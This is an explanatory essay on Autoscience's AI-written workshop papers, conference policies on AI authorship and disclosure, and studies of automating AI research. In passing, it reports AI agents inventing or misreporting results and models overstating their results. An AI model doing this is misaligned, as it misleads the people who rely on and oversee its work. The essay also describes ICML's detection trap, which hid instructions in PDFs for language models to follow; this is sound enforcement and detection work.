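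In its defence, Autoscience argued that research that meets scientific standards should not be automatically disqualified because of "who – or what – created it". This is a good argument against banning AI-generated research, but someone who fully accepts it can still think the company should have asked before running a test. Autoscience did publicly announce Carl's role, in line with its own call for clear attribution, but only after the reviewers had finished.

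Autoscience's plan for a NeurIPS 2025 workshop on research by autonomous systems would have solved the problem of consent, because everyone involved would have known what they were reviewing. Undark interviewed Cowan for an article published after NeurIPS 2025, but the article does not mention the workshop. It is unclear what became of the plan, including whether Autoscience submitted a proposal that NeurIPS turned down or never submitted one.

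### A conference that required AI authors

Researchers at Stanford University and the company Together AI created Agents4Science, a venue that required an AI system to be the main author of each paper and also used AI systems as reviewers. The organisers published the authors' disclosures of AI involvement, the AI reviews and the prompts used to generate those reviews. Nobody from Autoscience is on the list of organisers.

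Agents4Science's *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025* gives the reasons for the rule. Almost all journals and conferences prohibit AI authors, which gives researchers a reason to hide or play down what AI did. The organisers wanted to see what the systems could do in the open, and to work out standards for attribution and verification where mistakes would cause little harm.

A separate venue for AI-written papers solves the problem of consent, and AI reviewers save human time. But such a venue would not have given Autoscience the credibility it wanted. Carl's result attracted attention because ordinary reviewers had judged the papers, and passing review by people who treat a paper like any other is more impressive than passing at a conference designed for AI authors.

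The organisers' argument about hiding is plausible but incomplete, because a conference can refuse to list an AI system as an author and still require the human authors to describe everything the system did. Most of the rules that followed Carl's submissions take a version of this approach.

### What conferences now require

For its next conference, in 2026, ICLR required authors to disclose any use of language models in the paper and on the submission form, and held them responsible for everything the models produced. In a case much like Carl's, where a language model produces "an entire piece of research", the policy still required a human author for accountability.

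Sui said that ICLR's main conference does not allow purely AI-written papers, but the written policy prohibits only undisclosed AI use and papers without a human author. He may have meant papers that nobody takes responsibility for.

Enforcement is difficult because software that detects AI-generated text makes mistakes. In November 2025, after complaints about AI-generated submissions and reviews, ICLR announced that it would reject papers with extensive undisclosed AI use. It used detection software to find suspicious papers, but acted only if an area chair or a more senior chair found concrete evidence, such as false claims or invented references. ICLR (2026) later reported that it had enforced the policies largely by flagging reviews that a language model had probably written and by finding references to nonexistent publications.

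These methods catch careless authors, but they would probably have missed Carl's papers because Autoscience's staff corrected the citations by hand. When an AI-generated paper has been carefully checked, the rule still depends on the authors' honesty.

ICLR 2027 requires authors to include a section on AI use, which does not count towards the page limit. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires them to disclose AI use for tasks such as proposing hypotheses, designing experiments, implementing methods and interpreting results. It only recommends disclosure for drafting parts of the paper, searching for literature and formatting references. Autoscience would therefore have to disclose nearly everything that made Carl unusual, although not necessarily that Carl wrote the text.

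A disclosure section partly removes the blinding that Sakana's experiment relied on. Reviewers would still not know who the authors are, but they would know that an AI system did the research and might judge the paper more harshly. Sakana AI raised this problem in 2025, asking whether people should judge the science on its merits before learning where it came from. A team repeating Sakana's experiment at ICLR's main conference would now need an exemption from the disclosure rule.

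ICLR also limited how many papers people can submit in 2027. No author may have more than 20, and a group without a qualified reviewer may submit only one. A start-up whose staff had never published at a major conference could therefore not send four papers by its AI system to the main conference. Groups without a qualified reviewer sent about 20% of the submissions in 2026, and ICLR accepted the ones that reached full review at about half the rate of other papers. ICLR publishes all authors' names after review, even if it rejects the paper, because it believes people who ask for a reviewer's time should be willing to put their names to the work.

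The chairs of the NeurIPS 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a viewpoint instead of reporting experiments, were stricter. Authors could use AI in their research but had to write the papers themselves, using AI only for copy-editing and similar changes. NeurIPS rejected 178 of the 969 submissions (18.4%) based on a commercial AI detector and other evidence. For another 123, it asked the authors to show through earlier drafts that the ideas were their own. The chairs argued that submitting AI-generated text leaves the work of verifying it to the reviewers.

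ICLR is most concerned with whether AI did the research, while the NeurIPS track is mainly concerned with whether AI wrote the text. The difference makes sense because a position paper's contribution is its written argument, so readers need to know that the author means it. In an experimental paper, the hypothesis, code and results matter more than who wrote the text.

| Venue | Who can be an author | Disclosure of AI use | A paper like Carl's |
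|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2025, as applied by ICBINB | Not a language model | No explicit rule | Allowed if Carl counts as an "assist tool" |
| Agents4Science 2025 | An AI system must be the main author | Required | Allowed |
| ICLR 2026 | At least one person | Required for any use | Allowed if disclosed |
| ICML 2026 | Not a language model | Encouraged for notable uses | Allowed if a person contributed significantly |
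| NeurIPS 2026 position papers | People, who must also write the text | Required | Not allowed |
| ICLR 2027 | Authors answer for all content | Required section | Allowed if disclosed |

### ICML's 497 rejections

In March 2026, ICML rejected 497 papers, about 2% of its submissions, in the largest penalty of this period. People who had submitted those papers had used AI to review other papers, breaking a promise about how they would review.

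ICML had made consent part of its review process. Under its Policy A, reviewers could not use language models. Under Policy B, they could use them to understand a paper and polish a review. According to ICML's *Intro LLM Policy*, reviewers stated which policy they preferred, and authors could require Policy A for their own papers. ICML then matched papers with compatible reviewers, and did not assign Policy A to any reviewer who strongly preferred Policy B.

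To find violations, the organisers added invisible text to the PDF of each submission, instructing any language model to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, which allows about 14 billion pairs, so a reviewer would almost never use the right two by accident. A person also checked every flagged review. In *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues put the chance of even one false accusation at 1 in 10,000.

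The trap caught 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed to Policy A. 398 of those people were reviewing in return for their own submissions, and ICML rejected the 497 papers connected with them. There were more papers than those 398 reviewers because one person could fulfil the reviewing requirement for two papers. The true number of violations was probably higher, since a reviewer could avoid detection by rewording the text.

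The offence was breaking an agreement, and the organisers stressed that they were not judging the quality of the reviews. ICML also tested its reviewers with hidden text. This can be reconciled with asking for consent because the reviewers had accepted the rule that the test enforced, the conference organisers ran it, and the method was publicly known for almost the whole review period. As far as anyone has reported, Carl's reviewers had not agreed to anything similar.

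### Why authors have to answer for a paper

Most publishers exclude AI systems from authorship because the systems cannot take responsibility for the work, however much of it they do. *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, cites this position from the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals.

Bjerre (2026), in *AI Does Not Necessarily Subtract From Human Authorship*, defends a similar idea for writing in general. A Danish minister had told an entrepreneur that he had not really written his own autobiography because he had used AI. Bjerre replies that an author must be able to answer for a text but need not be its only source. On this view, AI threatens authorship only when people lose the ability to understand, evaluate and redirect the work.

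Connecting credit with accountability has practical benefits. Readers need someone to ask when a result looks wrong, and conferences need someone to penalise if it turns out to be invented. An author who gains from a good paper and suffers for a false one has a reason to check it. Carl has no career or reputation of its own to lose. Listing it as the author would mostly advertise Autoscience's product, and would not show who at the company had checked the experiments.

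However, the need for accountability shows only that a person must be on the author list, which is what ICLR's 2026 policy requires. It does not justify the usual rule that an AI system must be left off. Journals sometimes credit authors who died before publication, and in large collaborations few people could defend every part of a paper. These papers are acceptable because somebody on the list can answer for the whole. By the same reasoning, an AI system could be listed alongside a responsible person.

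A better reason to leave the system off the author list is that a name contains very little information. A disclosure statement can explain which steps the system carried out and who checked them. Kretschmer (2026) gives an example in *On AI Disclosures*, an essay that calls for journals and conferences to require detailed disclosure. He reports that he used GPT-5.6 Sol to find historical examples and legal precedents, to recall words he could only define and to help with the bibliography, and that he wrote all the text himself.

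The rules also have a gap when people contribute almost nothing to a paper. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* requires the authors to be exactly the individuals who made a significant contribution, and every co-author must have approved the final version. Suppose an AI system chooses a question, runs the experiments and writes the paper, and an employee presses "submit". Nobody could then be the author, because the system is not eligible and the employee did not make a significant contribution.

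One way to close the gap is to count checking a paper and taking responsibility for it as contributions. In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Guo (2026) proposes giving credit only for what standard AI tools could not reproduce, which could be the choice of problem, a decisive observation or taking responsibility for the result. Work the tools could reproduce would earn no credit, even if a person did it by hand. Under this approach, Autoscience's staff would deserve credit for reviewing Carl's code and rerunning its experiments, and perhaps for choosing the topic. They would deserve very little for the papers' ideas if, as the company says, Carl produced them.

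Taking responsibility for a paper has to involve more than signing it, though. Cowan told Buntz that research might soon build on earlier research "that no human has ever read". People can accept the blame for a paper they haven't read, but they can't explain or defend it. The company said it checked the workshop papers carefully, so somebody there could probably answer for them. That would be much harder with the hundreds of thousands of automated researchers Cowan hopes for.

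### The dispute in mathematics

In 2026, AI systems began to solve well-known open problems in mathematics, and the question of credit became more pressing. OpenAI listed only "OpenAI" as the author of its paper disproving the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs in a finite set of points in a plane can be the same distance apart. When the blog Computational Complexity named the researchers who had prompted the model and checked the proof, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI objected that the whole company had achieved the result. Anthropic soon announced its own disproof, and a reader of the blog remarked that "Claude" was now an author too.

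Readers can hold a company to account if it is named as the author, but they can't tell from its name which person understands the proof. Naming the model shows where the argument came from but leaves nobody to hold responsible.

Many mathematicians reject both options. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), drafted by Alper, Barany and colleagues, states that credit and responsibility belong to humans and "should not be given to automated systems". It asks mathematicians to disclose the tools they use and holds human authors solely responsible for correctness. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and more than 4,400 people have signed it.

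Some mathematicians refused to sign the declaration because they think an AI system that generates a valid proof could sometimes deserve authorship. Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* concedes that the declaration's position does not follow logically from the concept of an author, and calls it a political statement. That seems right, because the declaration is partly about what kind of profession mathematicians want, which a definition cannot settle.

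Human credit can be hard to assign as well. Dahlgren, in *The Leiden Declaration*, gives the example of another Erdős problem. Liam Price prompted GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved the problem, and several experts then verified the proof. Neither Price nor the experts found the proof, though the experts can vouch for it.

In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) would rather make authorship less important. They want mathematicians to give up an "ownership culture" based on priority and publication records, and to judge each other more by talks, discussion and oral examination. If a list of papers no longer decided who got a job, it would matter less whose name was on them, though companies would still want the publicity.

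The case for AI authorship is stronger for mathematical proofs than for experimental papers like Carl's. People, and sometimes computers, can check a complete proof line by line, so readers do not have to trust whoever produced it. An experimental paper reports the results of running a program, and readers usually have to trust that the program did what the text describes, so they have a greater need for a person who can answer for the paper.

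The Leiden Declaration also criticises companies for announcing results in press releases and blog posts, and insists that results go through peer review. Dahlgren suggests that AI companies announce results this way partly because mathematics has no suitable place for AI-generated work. Autoscience did send Carl's work to reviewers, but it apparently had no way to label the work as AI-generated while keeping the review blind. A compulsory disclosure section lets companies submit such work openly, provided reviewers are willing to judge it fairly once they know where it came from.

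## What the case says about automating AI research

Autoscience wants AI systems to do the research that improves AI systems, and it presented Carl's workshop acceptances as early evidence that they can. The end point is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves the process that trains its successors, and those successors improve the process further.

_Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_, by the research group Epoch AI, divides the work of a leading AI company into six categories and over sixty tasks. It rates each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it.

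Carl wrote papers that passed peer review, which is different from producing results that other researchers use or speeding up a laboratory's progress. Many accepted papers have no effect on later work, and a laboratory can get faster because AI debugs its code, even if the AI contributes no research ideas.

Carl's acceptances are evidence that an AI system, with the help described earlier, can write an acceptable workshop paper. They are much weaker evidence that it can produce useful results. The press coverage mentions no outside research that builds on the papers. The acceptances show almost nothing about how much Carl speeds up a laboratory's work, because Autoscience has not told the press how long its staff would have needed to do the same work without Carl.

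### Autoscience's case

Cowan's argument starts with the number of new papers. Autoscience counts more than 2,000 in machine learning each week, and Buntz mentions research suggesting that the volume doubles about every 23 months. At that rate, it would grow 37-fold in ten years. Cowan said human AI researchers have accepted that they will miss most of it because reading takes time away from experiments, while AIs "don't have to make that tradeoff."

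The argument also depends on scale. Cowan told Buntz in April 2025 that Autoscience was aiming for "full autonomy, without human intervention", so that it could run huge numbers of automated researchers at once and do ten years of AI research in one. He expected "truly significant new contributions" only at that stage, a more modest view of the workshop papers than the one in the company's headlines. By March 2026, according to SiliconANGLE, Autoscience aimed to compress a decade of machine-learning research "into months".

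A tenfold speed-up leaves very little room for people. If AI does a share f of the work s times faster and people do the rest at their old pace, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

To do ten years of research in one, people can keep at most a tenth of the work, even if the AI's share takes no time. If they keep a fifth, they can do at most five years of research in one. This is why full autonomy matters so much to Cowan. Staff who read every line of code and rerun every experiment, as Autoscience says they did for Carl, would soon become the bottleneck.

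Since then, Autoscience has turned towards commercial work. Its system won a silver medal in Santa 2025, a contest on the competition website Kaggle, against 3,300 teams. The company says no fully autonomous AI system had previously placed in a featured Kaggle contest with prize money. In one respect the medal is better evidence than a workshop acceptance, because Kaggle scores all entries by the same rule and the system can be compared with thousands of other teams. But Kaggle also supplies the problem and the measure of success, which researchers usually have to find for themselves.

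Autoscience then launched Mira, a product that puts research ideas into customers' machine-learning models. Cowan told Buntz that once a system can do research by itself, implementing ideas is harder than having them. He also described running 100 systems independently on the same goal and keeping the best results. The first customers are to use Mira for finance, manufacturing and fraud detection.

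In March 2026 the company raised $14 million in seed funding, led by the venture capital firm General Catalyst. This shows that investors expect a market for such a service, but neither Buntz nor SiliconANGLE reports a measured improvement in a customer's model. Cowan said that using the system to improve its own training was still "on our roadmap".

### Giving AI a real research question

The closest test of what Carl was meant to do came in the summer of 2026. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took one question from each of two papers that were under submission to NeurIPS 2026 and not yet public. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from what a model for tabular data was built to handle.

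Each question went to an agent, a language model that works through a long task using software tools. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for calls to the model and separate computing credits to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers, and had spent months on the same questions, then graded the results.

| Criterion | Personas | Data in tables |
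|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |

The agents did all the engineering. They repaired crashed computing jobs, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset the papers. People only fixed a bug in the surrounding software, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. Most of the researchers' colleagues had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors.

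The agents' early ideas were also reasonable, and resembled the authors' own first attempts. The agents' problems started when those ideas failed. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, based on small tests, then spent most of its remaining time on a paper arguing that such methods don't work. One of the graders, Viet Nguyen, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". When AI reviewers repeatedly judged the drafts too weak, the agents added caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

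Kirgis and colleagues found five cases where a helper agent had invented or misreported a result, but the main agent caught them all before the final draft, so dishonesty was not the main problem. This is an improvement on the older systems that described experiments they had never run.

A repeat of the second experiment using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways, except that this agent spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days and left nearly 100 hours unused.

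Two questions are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Some of the study's leaders also acknowledge that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. But the AI reviewers had raised many of the same objections as the human graders, so bias is less likely to explain the scores.

These rejections are consistent with Carl's acceptances, because the agents had to meet a much higher standard. Training a model on harmful answers can make it behave badly in general, but the personas agent found that training it only on the style of such answers did not, which was mildly surprising. Workshops welcome small and negative results, so a clearer paper about this might well have been accepted at one. If so, the agents of 2026 could have matched Carl's achievement and still been far from answering the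 questions they were given.

### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test with a more definite measure of success. Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models had never seen this method. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, although they ran experiments that cost thousands of dollars. The models' reports overstated their results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, even though they knew of the method.

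The comparison sets a rather high bar for the models, because Epoch AI chose a human idea that had already succeeded, while most human attempts to invent a training method presumably fail and never become papers. A team of people with the same budget might also have fallen well short. The 2% is especially hard to interpret because Kirgis and colleagues report that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in advanced AI research. Even so, models that reach 15% are still far from replacing the inventors.

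Newer models still do not clearly match human researchers at ordinary research work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee.

### Whether AI makes a laboratory faster

AI can speed up a laboratory's research even if it fails at whole projects. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a post from June 2026, argues that public tests cannot measure this and that the evidence has to come from inside AI companies. In September, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised the work, and Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the estimate. The increase in Claude's share does not by itself show that the work went faster.

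METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, looked directly at how fast Anthropic is improving its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), its staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data. They used an index of benchmark scores to compare Anthropic's progress since October 2025 with its progress between March 2024 and October 2025.

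| Analysis | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

METR estimates that Anthropic's overall pace is about twice the earlier rate, and guesses that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of that 0.9 increase, and without AI Anthropic would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

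This is stronger evidence about automating AI research than anything known about Carl, but outsiders cannot check much of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may not be a good guide to messier work. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues point out that measurement is also getting harder as models improve.

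METR's estimate is fairly consistent with the failures that Kirgis and colleagues observed. In the formula above, AI can double the speed of a project by taking over half of the work and doing it almost instantly. If that half is mostly engineering, people can still choose the questions and decide when to abandon an approach. A tenfold speed-up, like the one Autoscience wants, would require AI to take over most of those decisions too.

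Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, roughly a doubling of the pace because of AI. She warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Anthropic said on 10 November that it had met the threshold, but it based this on expected progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Mowshowitz (2026) emphasises in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

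Bottlenecks may be hard to see until a laboratory reaches them, though. In a post about Anthropic's code output, Thomas Kwa considers what happens if work other than coding strictly limits progress. A reader pointed out that if researchers used to spend half their time on that other work, even instant coding could only double their output. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

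The answer depends partly on whether AI gets better at research decisions. In an internal Anthropic test, reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Its choice matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This is quick progress, but the test covered single steps, whereas the agents studied by Kirgis and colleagues went wrong over days.

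### Why proofs give a different picture

By late 2026, AI was already producing important new ideas in mathematics and theoretical computer science. One example concerns the minimum spanning tree problem, which is to connect a set of towns as cheaply as possible, given the cost of every possible road between them. Computer scientists already had a method whose expected running time grows only in proportion to the number of roads, but it relied on random choices.

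Khanna, Putterman and Song (2026), in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, gave a method that is just as fast in this sense without using randomness, solving a problem that had been open for decades. They verified, simplified and clarified the main ideas, which they credited to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. By the end of the same month, *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), another paper written with AI help, had cited the result.

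An AI model came up with the central idea for a spanning-tree algorithm that experts wanted, and no one has shown that Carl has done as much. But the algorithm does not make language models better, so it is not an example of AI improving AI.

The main reason for the difference is how easily people can tell success from failure. In *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, Aaronson (2026) says he believed an AI-generated proof of a conjecture he had co-authored, although he did not yet understand the proof. He believed it because human experts had gone through it and it had a certificate from Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Understanding a proof can take much longer. Aaronson's wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, spent weeks with several colleagues working to understand another AI proof.

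Cowan's prospect of research based on papers that no human has read is therefore less alarming for proofs than for experiments. If a computer has checked a theorem, and someone has confirmed that the formal statement means what it should, others can safely build on it. Unread experiments have no such protection, so if one program accidentally trained on its test data, every later paper that relies on it inherits the error.

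Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, draws a similar contrast between mathematics and biology. Checking a candidate solution in mathematics takes almost no time or money, so a system can generate and score huge numbers of them. A biological experiment is slow and expensive, and often answers only part of the question.

AI research includes both kinds of work. Making a program run faster is close to Zitnik's mathematical case, and AI does well at it. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes a system that improved a calculation used in AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, by more than 15% over the best human version. The experts who set the task found its strategy similar to that of the best people, "but executed better". The post also discusses a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. AI systems helped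 with four recent improvements, but people made the deeper ones, including a new training algorithm that cut training time by 21%.

The same difference affects Autoscience's practice of running 100 systems and keeping the best results. Suppose two of the 100 produce something good. With a reliable score, the company can pick those two. With a reviewer who recognises both but also approves half of the other 98, it ends up with 51 approved results, only two of which are good. Running more systems would produce more good results, but also more bad ones that look good. The approach should therefore work better for a customer's fraud-detection model, where the company can measure errors, than for open-ended papers like Carl's.

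A reliable automatic reviewer would change this, and developers could use it to train AI scientists. The AI reviewers in a study by Kirgis and colleagues mostly rejected the agents' weak drafts, and the researchers considered whether these reviewers were good enough. But both final papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked equally good.

It is also uncertain how much AI progress depends on open-ended research, as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge. If most of it comes from improving well-defined scores, AI could speed it up a great deal without learning to choose good questions. Autoscience's Kaggle medal would then be better evidence than Carl's papers that AI can speed up progress. METR's results suggest that AI can do so at least somewhat by improving scores. It would be surprising if this fit ten years of research into one, because somebody has to decide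 which scores are worth improving.

### What becomes of human scientists

Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, told Undark that AI scientists made him a little uneasy, since generating hypotheses and reading the literature are what he does. He welcomes tools that help people do better science but thinks that "automating ourselves out of the process is terrible", and he asked how to get those tools without that outcome.

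Autoscience's plans don't offer much reassurance to researchers who worry that AI will replace them. Undark reports that companies say they do not intend to replace scientists, and Sakana AI expects scientists to "move up the food chain". But Buntz summarised Autoscience's pitch as the output of a full machine-learning research division without the staff, and Cowan expects AI systems to drive most research eventually. For now, the company is hiring machine-learning scientists.

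In *Autonomous scientific discovery*, a review of the field, Guo, Di and colleagues (2026) expect people to remain central to framing problems, critical judgement and accountability. The first two are close to what the agents lacked in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, so the forecast is plausible for the next few years, but weaknesses in current models are a poor basis for predicting a permanent division of labour. Nihar Shah, the computer scientist who tested AI scientists for hidden errors, was more cautious, telling Undark that people would still have a role even if the systems became extremely capable, then adding that this was "not entirely clear".

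David Leslie, of the Alan Turing Institute in London, gives a reason for keeping people involved in research that would apply even if AI were highly capable. He sees science as a social practice in which people interpret results, negotiate over them and bring their own values. It includes decisions about who gets to do science and whose questions get answered. He argues that a model trained to predict the best answer captures only a small part of this. He also sees many opportunities in AI's ability to find connections among vast numbers of variables.

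Leslie's argument does not show that an AI system's results are wrong, and a company that wants fewer errors in fraud detection may not care whether its research is a social practice. The argument is more convincing on who should direct research. Even if a system answered every question correctly, someone would still have to decide which questions deserve the money and computing power. Carl also relied on the practice Leslie describes. People wrote the research it drew on, and others checked its code and reviewed its manuscripts.

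Shah is generally optimistic about AI-driven discovery but worries about a flood of poor and unoriginal studies. If the 100,000 automated researchers Cowan envisions each wrote one paper a week, they would produce 50 times the 2,000 papers that Autoscience says already overwhelm human readers. Cowan told Undark that the company builds in standards such as reproducibility. In 2025 he had also told Buntz that its systems might eventually help reviewers by reproducing results at scale. Without that help, the extra papers would greatly worsen the problem Cowan started with, that there are too many papers for people to read.

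Critics quoted by Undark also fear that AI scientists will displace the next generation of researchers. Carl's short papers make this worry more concrete, because they are the kind of work that beginners do. A student who runs a small experiment and writes it up for a workshop learns to recognise a weak result and give up on a bad idea, skills that the agents of 2026 still lacked. If companies automate these first projects because they are the easiest to automate, universities will need another way to train the people meant to supervise AI systems.
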